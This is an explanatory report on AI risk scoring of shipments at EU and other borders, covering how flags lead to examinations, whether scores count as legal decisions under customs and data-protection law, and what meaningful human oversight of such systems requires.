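# Human Oversight and Accountability When AI Flags Shipments at the Border

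## How a shipment is scored, flagged and examined

Customs authorities collect duties and taxes on goods that cross a border and enforce the rules on what may cross, including those on drugs, weapons, unsafe toys and goods under sanctions. Officers examine only a small share of shipments, and customs agencies call the process of choosing them risk management. For a long time, the choice rested on officers' experience, tip-offs and written rules. In recent years, several agencies have added machine-learning models, which derive patterns from past cases instead of following rules written by a person. A model gives each shipment a risk score, a number or category estimating how likely the shipment is to break the rules or carry a threat. When the score passes a threshold set by people, the system flags the shipment for human attention or examination, before anyone has established a breach. An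 examination can be a check of documents, a scan or a physical search.

### Why agencies select

Customs agencies receive too many shipments to examine them all. According to the European Commission's statistics page *Goods bought online*, close to 5.9 billion consignments worth less than 150 euros each, most of them online purchases, entered the EU in 2025, up 26% in a year. In the first half of 2025, such consignments made up around 97% of imported parcels but about 2.1% of import value, at an average price under 9 euros. Lithuanian Customs processed 8.43 million documents in 2025, 31% more than in 2024, with 1,893 staff and 370 vacant posts, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

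The share of goods that anyone checks has fallen as a result. Citing a Commission report, *At the border*, in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, puts product-compliance checks at 65 per million imported items in 2025, down from 203 per million in 2022. These checks cover safety and product standards, which are only part of what customs does. The European Commission (2026) reported that customs refused entry to an average of 13 items per million in 2024. In a separate control operation, officers checked 20,000 toys and small electronics, and more than half failed EU product standards. Those two kinds of goods don't represent all parcels, but the gap between the refusal rate and the failure rate suggests that most faulty goods pass unseen, and that customs would find many more of them by choosing better which parcels to open.

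Opening more containers is also very slow and costly, according to *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues, 2016). Officers have to document each search well enough for the record to serve as evidence, and handle the goods carefully because an innocent owner may claim compensation. Searches also delay the goods, and agencies are accountable for delays. Lithuanian Customs aimed to process 78% of standard import declarations within an hour in 2025 and managed 74.46%.

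### From filing to flag

Suppose a company in an EU country buys a forty-foot container of air fresheners from a supplier in Asia. As the importer, the company is legally responsible to customs for the goods. Before the ship docks, the carrier or freight forwarder sends customs an Entry Summary Declaration, which contains safety and security details about the cargo, through the EU's advance cargo system, Import Control System 2. The importer, or a customs broker it hires, also files an import declaration giving the type, origin, quantity and value of the goods.

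The EU is shifting more of the duty to supply advance cargo information onto the importer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/2108* (2026) sets up a new Union Customs Code, which becomes generally applicable on 21 September 2027, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *EU Customs Reform*. Under the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), the text that went to the final vote, the importer supplies this information by default, and others may do so only in specific cases. A careless tariff code or a false value in the filing goes straight into the shipment's score and affects every later step.

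Software then compares the filing with existing customs records on the importer, the supplier, the route and the goods. Agencies combine four kinds of tool to do this.

| Tool | What it works from | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Conditions that officers write, such as a certain product on a certain route | A match or no match |
| Model trained on past examinations | Features of earlier shipments and what officers found in them | A score for likeness to past breaches |
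| Anomaly detector | The normal pattern of trade, with no need for examples of breaches | A measure of how unusual the shipment is |
| Image-recognition tool | X-ray images | Labels or boxes on the image, often with a score |

These methods fail in different ways. A smuggler who works out a fixed rule can avoid triggering it. A model trained on past examinations is limited to the kinds of breach that officers have already found, and this problem grows when the model is also used to choose the next examinations. An anomaly detector will flag a new importer's first shipment, which is unusual but usually innocent. An image tool can't be used until somebody scans the cargo.

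Lithuania's customs service introduced a rules-based method for tariff checks in 2024. In 2025 it added a machine-learning model that assesses whether the declared value of goods is reliable and calculates how much extra duty the importer might owe.

Targeting officers supply the rules behind a shipment's score, a data team chooses the variables and trains the model, and a vendor may have written the code. Managers then set the threshold for flagging shipments according to how many officers can examine. If 10,000 containers arrive in a day and officers can examine 200, the threshold has to sit near the 200th-highest score, however high or low that score is. The same container of air fresheners might therefore be flagged on a quiet day but not on a busy one. Managers may also use random controls, which are examinations of shipments chosen by chance regardless of score. Rogers and colleagues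 explain these as a way to catch criminals who have learned to make their shipments look low-risk.

If the container scores above the threshold, customs can place a hold on it, which prevents the goods from being released while officers check them. A targeting officer opens the file, compares the score with the documents and any intelligence on the parties, and either lifts the flag or sends the container to the scanner.

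### The scan, and what the image tool adds

Most cargo scanners pass X-rays or gamma rays through the container and produce a flat image of its contents, which an operator searches for anomalies and anything that does not match the declared load. The search is hard because a forty-foot container has roughly a thousand times the volume of a cabin bag. Rogers and colleagues point out that a handgun fills much of a baggage image but is tiny and surrounded by clutter in a cargo image.

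Indian Customs scans only the consignments that its risk system has selected, and it has trained four models to analyse the X-ray images. *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution* (Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar, 2026) describes them. One proposes a product class for the goods, one estimates whether the load is as uniform as the declaration implies, one locates objects, and one predicts weight from the density of the declared goods. The officer studies the image while receiving the models' results, then marks it "suspicious" or "not suspicious". Officers have found cigarettes this way in cargo declared as air fresheners. Utpat and colleagues, who work for the agency, report a higher hit rate (the share of the models' predictions that lead to an irregularity) but give no figures.

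Lithuania's DIRVA is a fuller example because its use in the working day is documented. Lithuania borders Russia and Belarus, and its customs service X-rays much of the freight that crosses. *Smarter Screening*, a World Trade Organization case study, reports around 1,000 images a day when all border posts are open. Closures have since reduced traffic, and the annual report's counts for 2025 (101,728 road vehicles and 76,846 rail cars) average about 490 scans a day. The scans come in bursts, though. A single train can bring around 60 wagons, each with its own customs documents, and analysts have up to 30 minutes for the whole train, which is at most about half a minute per wagon on average.

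LRT (2022), Lithuania's public broadcaster, reported that the scanner at the Kena rail crossing can image trains moving at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The delays came from the work analysts did around each image. They used to match each wagon to its declaration by hand, comparing wagon numbers, documents and scanning dates. They also judged by eye whether a poor image needed retaking, and often had to drop other work when new scans came in. A mistake over a wagon number could send officers to search the wrong wagon while the risky one continued its journey.

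In October 2023 the customs department signed a contract with Novian Systems, a software company in Vilnius, to build a system to take over these steps. TED's *Lithuania-Vilnius* (2023), the award notice in the EU's procurement register, gives a price of 1.84 million euros before VAT. The experience of a bidder's experts counted for 60% of its score and price for 40%, so any accuracy requirement had to be in the technical specification. Development and rollout took about two years. Analysts tested pilot versions before full deployment, and users then had a week of training.

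When a wagon passes the scanner, DIRVA opens a case and runs a fixed series of checks:

1. It assesses the quality of the image and, if the image is unusable, indicates why a rescan is necessary.
2. It identifies the type of vehicle or wagon and selects the algorithm for that type.
3. It extracts the wagon number from the image, comparing both sides of the wagon where it can, and matches the number to the customs declaration, with the scanning date as a further check.
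4. It analyses the X-ray image for anomalies, gives a risk score as a percentage, and draws a box round any suspected undeclared item.
5. It ranks the wagons by risk.

A percentage score can be treated as a probability only if someone has confirmed that, for example, about 80 in every 100 wagons scored at 80% hold something they should not.

An analyst at headquarters sees scans from all the border posts in one place. According to the WTO, the analyst always makes the final decision on whether to rescan a vehicle and whether officers should search it, and DIRVA makes no legally binding decision. The system stores the algorithm's metrics and a record of what each user did, so a supervisor can review a case.

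The analyst still decides every case, but the ranking determines how much attention each one gets. An analyst who has thirty minutes for sixty wagons and spends two minutes on each of the top ten has twelve seconds for each of the rest. This matters most for low-scoring wagons, where a miss goes undetected unless someone searches the wagon anyway.

### Search, release, seizure

If the analyst or targeting officer orders a search, officers on site open the container and compare the goods with the papers. If the air fresheners match, customs releases them. If the officers have a doubt they cannot settle during the search, the hold continues while a laboratory tests a sample or the importer produces documents. If they find cigarettes behind the first row of boxes, they seize the goods and start proceedings that can end in a penalty. Which of these steps legally counts as a decision about the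 importer is contested.

In 2025, Lithuanian customs officers drew up 1,472 seizure protocols and 3,471 administrative offence protocols, and opened 195 pre-trial investigations. They refused to release goods 10,225 times on sanctions grounds alone. These totals cover every kind of control, and DIRVA was new that year, so they don't measure its accuracy. Officers also get leads from sources other than software. Lithuanian Customs attributes 81% of its detected cigarette smuggling cases to criminal intelligence.

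After a physical search, staff enter the result in DIRVA. Analysts can use these results to evaluate the system, and developers can use them to train the models further. The customs department planned for further training from the start, since the 2023 contract called for conditions that would allow the system's further "autonomous" training.

### Korea's system

The Korea Customs Service has gone further in acting on a score alone. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Risk Management of Korea Customs Service* (Jeong, 2025), a presentation by one of the agency's directors, describes a central targeting centre, founded in 2017, that has used AI models on imports since 2019, alongside rules and random selection. The centre selects ships to search on arrival, containers to seal before they travel inland, declared goods to inspect, and declarations to audit after clearance. The selection rate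 also varies with the trader's past compliance and its grade as an authorised economic operator, a status for firms that customs has vetted.

The 2019 version already included a model for high-risk relationships within the supply chain. The 2022 cargo version lists four such patterns, including a particular consignee with particular goods, and a freight forwarder with a certain consignor and planned storage location. Jeong's list of algorithms also includes autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild ordinary records. They rebuild unusual records poorly, so the size of the error can serve as an anomaly score.

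High-risk shipments go to officers for inspection, and the results feed back into the system automatically. Low-risk import declarations clear automatically, a change that Jeong presents as a way to reduce officers' workload. In Lithuania, an analyst reviews the score before anyone decides whether to search. In Korea, no officer has to act before goods with a low-scoring import declaration go through, and a random control may be the only way to discover that a declaration was wrongly cleared.

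Article 38 of the EU's new customs code, in the Council's text, provides for AI in risk analysis within a future EU Customs Data Hub, the shared platform that is to replace national customs systems. How much this permits is still unclear, and the Lithuanian and Korean systems raise three questions about it. An analyst with half a minute per wagon is formally in charge, so the first question is how involved people must be, and how much time they need, for their oversight to be meaningful. The second is what it would take to supervise a system like DIRVA, which its developers can retrain on the results of searches that its own ranking prompted. Korea already lets a model's score clear a declaration, so the third is whether, and on what terms, the law can authorise a tool to decide.

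## Which step counts as a decision

Most of an importer's legal protection begins when customs makes a decision. Under the new Union Customs Code, as the Council of the European Union adopted it, customs must tell a person its grounds before deciding against them and let them respond, except in cases such as fraud investigations and threats to public safety. The decision must then give reasons and mention the right of appeal, which has at least two stages. Articles 8, 13 and 18 contain these duties. Nothing comparable applies to a score or a flag. When a container sits in port for twelve days because of its score, the importer's rights depend on whether customs made a decision during that time.

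The new Code is law, but most of it doesn't apply yet. All national delegations voted for the Council's text on 3 September 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3931/26* (2026). The European Parliament then gave its final approval, as Mondaq's *The EU’s Largest Customs Overhaul in Decades is Almost Final* (2026) reports. The Official Journal published the Code on 19 September, according to *Regulation* (2026), its entry in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex. Parliament approved the Council's text, so the Council's article numbers should hold for the published law. The 2013 Code governs imports until the new one replaces it in September 2027.

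### From flag to decision

Under Article 5(10), an act by customs authorities under customs legislation is a customs decision if it rules on a specific case and has legal effects for someone. The Code has separate terms for the earlier steps. It also uses "control" for any customs check, from a document review to a physical search or an audit of the firm. The table applies these terms to the container of air fresheners.

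| Term in the Code | Meaning | The container |
|---|---|---|
| Risk signal, Article 5(35) | An indication of a possible risk, produced by automated processing | The software flags it |
| Risk analysis result, Article 5(36) | A finding that the risk is or is not present, reached automatically or by a person who assesses the signal | A targeting officer, or the software, confirms the flag |
| Control recommendation, Article 5(38) | A conclusion on whether to act on the risk, and when and where | The targeting centre recommends a scan on arrival |
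| Control decision, Article 5(39) | The individual act by which customs decides whether a control takes place | Customs selects the container for the scan |
| Customs decision, Article 5(10) | A ruling on a particular case, with legal effects | Customs refuses to release the goods |

A flag is therefore a risk signal, and selection for examination is a control decision. A control decision is easy to confuse with a "decision" in the Code's general sense, because the terms share a word and the article numbers have changed. Article 5(39) of the 2013 Code gave the general definition of a decision, which the Council's correlation table now matches to Article 5(10) of the new Code. Article 5(39) of the new Code defines a control decision, so a reader who looks up an Article 5(39) reference from an older judgment there will find the wrong definition.

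The Code does not settle whether a control decision can also be a customs decision. An importer could point out that Article 18 grants an appeal against any decision by customs authorities under customs legislation, without using the defined term. Customs could answer that the definition applies because Article 18 is in a chapter headed "Customs decisions", and that the Code defines the two terms separately because they mean different things. Customs has the stronger argument, but no court has yet applied the new wording. The definition itself is easier to judge by looking at particular shipments.

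### Four shipments

If customs selects the container for a scan because of its score, it is acting in a particular case, and the selection has legal consequences. Under Article 65, the importer bears the cost of moving and handling goods for examination. Once customs has told the importer that it intends to examine the goods, Article 79 bars the importer from amending its filing, and the importer can only ask for a correction after release. Under Article 80, the importer also cannot withdraw the filing until the examination has taken place.

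Selecting a shipment for a scan is probably not a customs decision, even though it has legal effects. Customs has decided to look at the goods but has not ruled on them, and it may release them the same afternoon. Treating selection as a decision would also give smugglers a hearing before every scan, and so time to react. The exception for fraud investigations would reduce that risk, but customs would still owe reasons and an appeal for each scan.

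Now suppose customs holds the container for twelve days. If customs has reason to believe that the goods break the rules or pose a serious risk, Article 77 requires it to suspend their release and record "their decision" to do so. Because of that wording, and because the importer can't sell the goods, a suspension is a strong candidate for a customs decision. Customs consults the authority responsible for, say, product safety. If that authority doesn't reply within the limit in its own legislation, or within five days where there is no limit, customs must release the goods. If the authority asks for more time, the suspension can last up to 90 days. A twelve-day suspension therefore needs either a longer limit in the authority's legislation or a request for more time.

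But customs may never have suspended anything. The container may have spent the twelve days waiting for a scanner, an officer or a laboratory. The importer can't remove the goods without permission, and Article 77 sets no deadline for finishing a control. Unless a court treats the delay as a decision, the importer loses the same twelve days and has nothing to appeal.

A refusal to release the container is a customs decision on any reading, because customs has ruled that the goods may not enter. A score alone should not be enough to justify a refusal. Under Article 77, a "reason to believe" is enough to suspend release, but a refusal requires either an unmet legal condition or evidence that the goods or the filing are wrong. A score of 80% summarises how similar shipments turned out, so it may be a good reason to open the container but is hardly evidence of what this one holds.

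Article 66 weakens that safeguard. After finding non-compliant goods in one consignment, customs must assess whether goods in other consignments present a similar risk. It may then deem those goods non-compliant and refuse them, unless the importer proves that they comply. The Commission is to set the criteria for similarity. If those criteria allow customs to use a model to identify similar consignments, customs could refuse goods that nobody had opened based on the model's output.

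The last case is a parcel that enters because nobody selected it. Under Article 77(7), customs counts as having released the parcel once a set period has passed. There is a fair case for calling this a customs decision, although nobody ruled on the parcel in the ordinary sense. Release has legal effects because it places the goods under a customs procedure, and recital 58 (part of the Code's explanatory preamble) lists letting time pass among the options customs decides between. Calling release a decision would do little for the importer, because customs has to hear the importer and give reasons only when a decision is adverse. Other people would have cause to complain, such as a competitor who follows the rules or a family that receives an unsafe toy. But Article 18 gives an appeal only to someone whom the decision concerns "directly and individually", which would be hard for either to show.

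### Release without an officer

According to Recital 59, goods are released by lapse of time because traders who file on time need certainty and customs can't react to every consignment. The Commission will fix the length of the period and may vary it by type of traffic or border crossing point. For online sales, the period starts when the goods arrive in the EU, and for other imports when they reach their final destination. In 2025, 5.9 billion low-value consignments entered the EU, about 16 million a day, so lapse of time could become the normal way for a parcel to clear customs.

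The score affects the outcome before the period ends. Article 55 requires authorities to choose what to check on the basis of risk management and "primarily on automated risk analysis". If a parcel scores below the threshold, the software does not flag it, no officer opens a file, and the parcel goes to its buyer when the period ends. The low score may be the only assessment the parcel received, even though the software never issued a release. In Korea, low-risk import declarations clear automatically, which leads to the same result in fewer steps.

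Under Article 77, release is not proof that goods comply with the law. Customs can still inspect the importer's records under Article 68 and, where it is still possible, the goods. These later checks are much less useful for a parcel than for a container still in a warehouse. One reason given in Recital 78 for a new handling fee is that online purchases go straight to the consumer, which makes it impossible for other authorities to check them after clearance. For most parcels, a low risk score therefore settles the outcome without any person having seen the case.

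From 1 July 2028, some firms will also be able to release their own goods. Article 31 creates the status of Trust and Check trader for firms in the EU with at least two years of regular customs operations, a clean record and sound finances. Before granting the status, customs examines three years of the firm's data. The firm must give customs information on the movement and compliance of its goods as close to real time as technically possible. At least every two years, customs monitors the firm in depth and visits it.

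Under Article 78 and recital 60, such a firm can release imported goods on behalf of customs when they reach its premises. Customs may also authorise it to carry out certain checks. If the firm has reason to believe that goods break the rules, it must notify customs immediately, and customs then decides whether to release or check them. The Council of the European Union's *Modernising the EU customs union* describes the result as release "without any active customs intervention at all in some cases".

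A person may well be involved in these releases, but they work for the importer. The firm's status also counts in its favour in risk management, so customs is less likely to select the goods that the firm releases for itself. Customs can still check them at any time, including at random. It is doubtful whether such a release is a customs decision, because Article 5(10) requires an act "by the customs authorities", while the definition of release in Article 5(48) also covers acts by other persons on their behalf.

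### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) divides the rule into four conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on the processing, the processing must be automated, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Where the GDPR permits such decisions by exception, the safeguards in Article 22(3) include the right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the outcome, as *The explanation dialogues* (2025) sets out.

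Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), much automated decision-making supplements human judgment and so seems to escape the prohibition. The rule that preceded Article 22 was a "dead letter" in practice. An agency could hope to stay outside Article 22 by having an officer confirm each output.

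On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The case is known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency that calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed the figure to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA maintained that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the ruling brings many scoring services within Article 22 even where a person nominally decides elsewhere.

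The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It relied on the finding that a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse, so the score in effect determined the outcome. It was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, because the agency would not have made a decision, and the bank could not give one, because it would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

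The closest parallel to SCHUFA in customs is the relationship between the new EU Customs Authority and national officers. Under Article 57, the Authority will run common risk analysis and issue control recommendations to national customs. Article 58 requires national customs to tell the Authority why it didn't follow a recommendation, and recital 50 refers to "compelling reasons" for departing from one. In both cases, one body assesses the risk and another acts on the assessment, often without knowing how the first arrived at it. Whether officers draw strongly on the recommendations will depend on how often they depart from them, and on how much work the Commission's rules require to explain a departure.

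An examination still has to affect someone as seriously as a refused loan does. A Dutch court considered a similar point in a case about SyRI, a government system that combined data to identify people at higher risk of welfare fraud. The system produced risk reports, which marked people as worth investigating, much as a flag marks a container. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court agreed with the claimants that submitting a risk report significantly affected the person, but found that it had no legal effect. The court gave no opinion on whether the report met the GDPR's definition of an automated decision, but it weighed the significant effect when it considered whether the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life.

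Article 5(10) of the Customs Code requires legal effects, while Article 22 of the GDPR also covers similarly significant effects. A flag that leads to a long hold and heavy storage costs might therefore meet the GDPR test without being a customs decision.

### Companies and travellers

Most importers can't use the GDPR test, however, because they are companies and the GDPR protects only natural persons. Article 5(5) of the Customs Code, by contrast, defines "person" to include companies and other bodies that can perform legal acts, so a company has the same rights as an individual once there is a customs decision. Before then, it can't rely on either the Code's duties or Article 22 of the GDPR.

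The GDPR protects natural persons, which in the cargo trade include sole traders who import goods and private buyers whose names and addresses are on parcels. For online sales, the new Code makes the seller or the platform the importer. The seller, usually a company, then has the importer's rights under the Code, while the buyer may have rights under the GDPR if a model used personal data to assess the parcel. It is arguable, though, whether the score concerns the buyer or only the parcel. Recital 45 also allows authorities to restrict people's data protection rights for as long as necessary to protect risk analysis and controls.

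A company could still ask a court to borrow the reasoning in SCHUFA when it interprets the Customs Code. The comparison might persuade the court, though it wouldn't be binding. The problem that worried the Court in SCHUFA doesn't depend on personal data, since an importer may also be told that an officer made the choice and then learn that the officer can't explain the score. However, the Court was interpreting a law meant to protect individuals, and Article 5(10) is worded differently and doesn't mention automation or similarly significant effects.

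Travellers are in a stronger position than most importers, at least on paper, because a traveller is always a natural person. Customs controls include luggage inspections, and Article 55 covers persons as well as goods, so customs can select a suitcase based on a score under the same rules as a container. If the authority is acting against crime, the Law Enforcement Directive may apply instead of the GDPR. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 policy documents, found that the directive places similar restrictions on automated processing by criminal law enforcement agencies. Twenty of the 41 documents restricted "solely" automated decisions.

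These protections have the same limits as Article 22. An officer who asks the traveller to open the suitcase adds a human step, and a ten-minute search is unlikely to count as a significant effect, though hours of questioning or a refusal of entry could. A company that loses a seasonal order because of a twelve-day hold may suffer far more than the traveller, yet it has no equivalent protection against automated decisions.

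### The claim that a flag is only advice

Agencies can defend automated selection by arguing that the software only marks shipments for attention, that an officer decides what happens to each marked shipment, and that the importer's position is unchanged until the officer decides. They can then conclude that no decision has been automated. Each step of this argument is open to objection.

Besides marking some shipments, the software in practice ends the process for those it leaves unmarked, because the law releases any shipment that is not selected. Since officers examine only a small share of shipments, most are released this way. A flag instead starts a process in which someone may look at the file.

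When managers set the threshold, they accept in advance that every shipment scoring below it will go through. A defender could call this a human decision about those shipments, and somebody should answer for it, but it is a general policy, and Article 5(10) requires a ruling on a particular case. The threshold also changes with staffing, and no manager considered the individual parcel. Under Article 38(4) of the Code, acts performed through the Customs Data Hub remain the acts of the authorities that use it, even when automated. That helps to settle whose act a release is, but not whether anyone considered the case.

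In DIRVA, an officer does decide about flagged shipments, since an analyst at headquarters chooses which wagons to search. The new Code doesn't require a human decision at every step. Under Article 5(36), an automatic process can establish that a risk is present without a person assessing the signal. Even an officer's sign-off may add little if the officer has only seconds for each case or must justify every departure from the system's advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) considers this problem under the EU's 2024 AI Act, which requires human oversight of certain AI systems. In light of SCHUFA, it argues that a system's provider and user can meet the Act's requirements and make staff aware of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or rely on its lack of a warning, against other evidence), and still produce an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

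The remaining premise, that nothing changes for the importer until the officer decides, is the weakest for a container that software has selected automatically. Once selected, the container can no longer be released by lapse of time, and notice of an examination freezes the importer's filing. The importer may also have to pay for the handling. An agency can reasonably argue that these burdens don't amount to a ruling on the goods, but they are still burdens, and if software alone selected the container, no officer weighed them before the importer had to bear them.

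## What counts as human oversight

People may still control software that selects a container for a scan even if no officer has weighed the cost to the importer. The forms of control differ in what happens when nobody acts. With a human in the loop, the system's output has no effect until a person acts on it. With a human on the loop, the output takes effect unless a person monitoring the system steps in. Under system-level control, people set the software's aims and thresholds and decide in advance what would make them stop it, but they don't follow individual shipments.

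### What each form costs

At the port described earlier, 10,000 containers arrive in a day and officers can examine 200. Putting an officer in the loop for every container, at 30 seconds each, would take about 83 hours of work, or 12 officers on seven-hour shifts. Reading the declaration and checking the importer's record would take about five minutes per container and require 119 officers. A container that arrived when they were all busy would have to wait, even if its risk score was low. For parcels, this approach would be unworkable. About 16 million low-value consignments enter the EU each day, and spending 30 seconds on each would occupy about 19,000 officers daily, ten times the entire staff of Lithuania's customs service.

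Human review takes far less staff time when it starts only after the software has narrowed the field. If a targeting officer spends ten minutes on each of 200 flagged containers before ordering a scan, five officers can do the work, and only the flagged containers wait for them. The other 9,800 leave without human review. Lithuania's DIRVA also has a human in the loop, the analyst who orders each search.

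An officer on the loop would watch as the software sent containers to the scanner and would cancel any selection that looked mistaken. One or two people could cover 200 selections in a day. But the officer can only step in if the selection takes effect after a delay, and a half-hour delay holds up every flagged container by half an hour. Monitoring the releases is much harder, since one officer on an eight-hour shift would have under three seconds for each of the 9,800 unflagged containers. The new Customs Code allows release by lapse of time, and customs may select a parcel at any moment before the period ends. This counts as having a human on the loop only if somebody is watching the parcels, and officers can watch only a small fraction of them.

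Most parcels are therefore subject only to system-level control. Managers choose what the model should look for, such as undeclared tobacco or undervalued shoes, set the threshold for flagging, and decide how many random controls to run. They also set stop conditions. They might switch the model off on a day when it flags three times the usual number of containers, or after a month in which officers find almost nothing in the ones it flags. This takes barely more staff as volume grows. If the port reserves 10 of its 200 daily examinations for random controls, it gives up 5% of its capacity, and up to ten importers a day wait for a scan that the model would not have triggered. But system-level control comes too late for the individual importer. If the model wrongly flags air fresheners, managers may need a month to notice, and by then the importer may have paid for several searches.

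### When a review is meaningful

A human reviewer protects the importer only if that person could reach a different result from the software. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examines why reviewers often can't. It calls oversight "meaningful" only when the reviewer's active involvement improves the quality of decisions. It adopts four conditions from earlier research. The reviewer needs a means to override the system, the information to evaluate its output, real freedom to disagree, and intentions that fit the role, such as a wish to prevent unfair outcomes. The EDPS also asks organisations to give reviewers enough time and to make sure they don't fear the consequences of an override.

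Human oversight in customs work requires authority, competence, information, time and freedom from penalty. Suppose a targeting officer has 30 seconds per flag, about as long as a Lithuanian analyst has per wagon when a full train comes in. The software has scored a container of air fresheners at 80% and drawn a box around a dense patch near the doors.

Even when the manual gives an officer the authority to lift a flag, local managers can take that authority away in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

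The officer can probably read an X-ray image, but judging the software is a separate skill. It depends on knowing how often the software has been wrong about pressurised cans, and an agency has to collect those error rates before it can teach them.

Information is scarcer because the screen shows the score and the box, while the packing list and the results of the importer's past searches may be in other systems. Adding an explanation, such as "new supplier, unusual weight", may not help much. The EDPS warns that explanations tend to cover a system's routine reasoning and may not expose the unusual case that the system handles poorly. An explanation could therefore make the officer more confident without showing anything that might contradict the flag.

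An officer can agree with the software in half a minute, but disagreeing means opening the packing list, considering whether the dense patch could be metal cans, and perhaps calling the broker, which might take five minutes at best. In a seven-hour shift, an officer can handle 840 flags at 30 seconds each, but only 84 at five minutes each. Managers who want reviewers to be able to disagree must find ten times as many officers or flag a tenth as many containers. The time needed depends on the question. The EDPS contrasts checking whether a photograph shows a person driving with judging whether it shows an offence. Similarly, an analyst can see within seconds that DIRVA has misread a wagon number, but not that a load is legitimate.

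An officer risks more by wrongly lifting a flag than by wrongly confirming one. If the officer lifts the flag and police later find cocaine, the system's log shows who lifted it. If the officer confirms the flag and the search finds nothing illegal, nobody is likely to ask why. According to the EDPS, operators may hesitate to override a system for fear that it will turn out to have been right. Clearance targets create the opposite pressure, to lift flags and keep goods moving. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded the number issued, and many went out without proper review.

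The officer with 30 seconds to review a flag has authority and some competence, but too little information and time, and more reason to fear one kind of mistake than the other. An agency shouldn't count this officer's check as meaningful review of anything beyond obvious faults. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises presuming that the process is automated and designing the oversight accordingly.

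### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Most of the duties in Article 14 fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or has it developed under its own name. A customs authority can be both the provider and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, part of its help desk for the Act, has the official wording.

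Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. An importer's storage costs do not clearly fall within these risks, although the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business.

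Paragraph 3 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 then lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) They must understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and to notice malfunctions. For an X-ray tool, that would include knowing which cargoes it reads badly.
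- (b) They must remain aware of automation bias.
- (c) They must be able to interpret the output correctly. An analyst would need to know whether 80% is a probability or only a place in a ranking.
- (d) They must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) They must be able to intervene in its operation or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. A safe halt at a port requires a fallback, because switching off the model with 5,000 containers still to score otherwise means releasing them all or holding them all.

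Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for border control, among other fields, if it treats the double check as disproportionate. Cargo models don't identify faces, so the paragraph affects only travellers.

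Article 26(2) also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to *Recital 73* in the preamble, as reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a high-risk system should also, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it can't override.

Of the five conditions of meaningful review, these rules cover authority, competence and information fairly well. They set no minimum time per case and don't protect an officer who disagrees, unless "support" is read that broadly. They also don't require a human in the loop. Paragraph 4 requires that overseers be able to override an output, so a system whose outputs normally take effect without review might still comply if an officer could step in.

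### Whether the Act covers cargo models

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and most of these fall under a closed list of uses in Annex III. Point 6 covers law enforcement, and point 7 covers migration, asylum and border control. Recital 59 in the preamble separates the administrative work of tax and customs authorities from law enforcement.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May 2026, place some customs systems outside point 6. One example is a risk management system that helps officers assess how likely goods are to break rules on food safety, product safety, intellectual property and so on. The guidelines also exclude systems that customs uses only for administrative import, export and transit procedures.

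Whether the exclusion applies depends on what customs intends to use the system for. The Commission treats a customs authority as a law enforcement authority when it investigates or detects customs crimes. A system used in that role is high-risk if it also matches one of the five uses in point 6. Four of these involve assessing people, for instance as possible offenders, victims or liars, and the fifth involves assessing the reliability of evidence. A model that scores containers for hidden cocaine is therefore probably not high-risk, even though smuggling cocaine is a crime. It becomes high-risk if it also profiles the individual brokers or private buyers behind the containers to detect smuggling. Labelling an offence administrative doesn't avoid this, because "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law, and courts consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as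 well as its national label.

Under point 7, whether a system is high-risk again depends on whether its output concerns goods or people. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives the example of software that flags vehicles with unusually long journeys and sends them for a technical inspection. This is out of scope if the output concerns only the vehicle, even if guards then routinely check the passengers. If the same licence-plate data produce an alert about a named traveller, the system is high-risk. In another of its examples, a system that analyses sensor data to detect people hidden in vehicles, and alerts officers to check, is in scope. A cargo X-ray tool that looks for cigarettes would therefore become high-risk if its provider added stowaway detection for border control.

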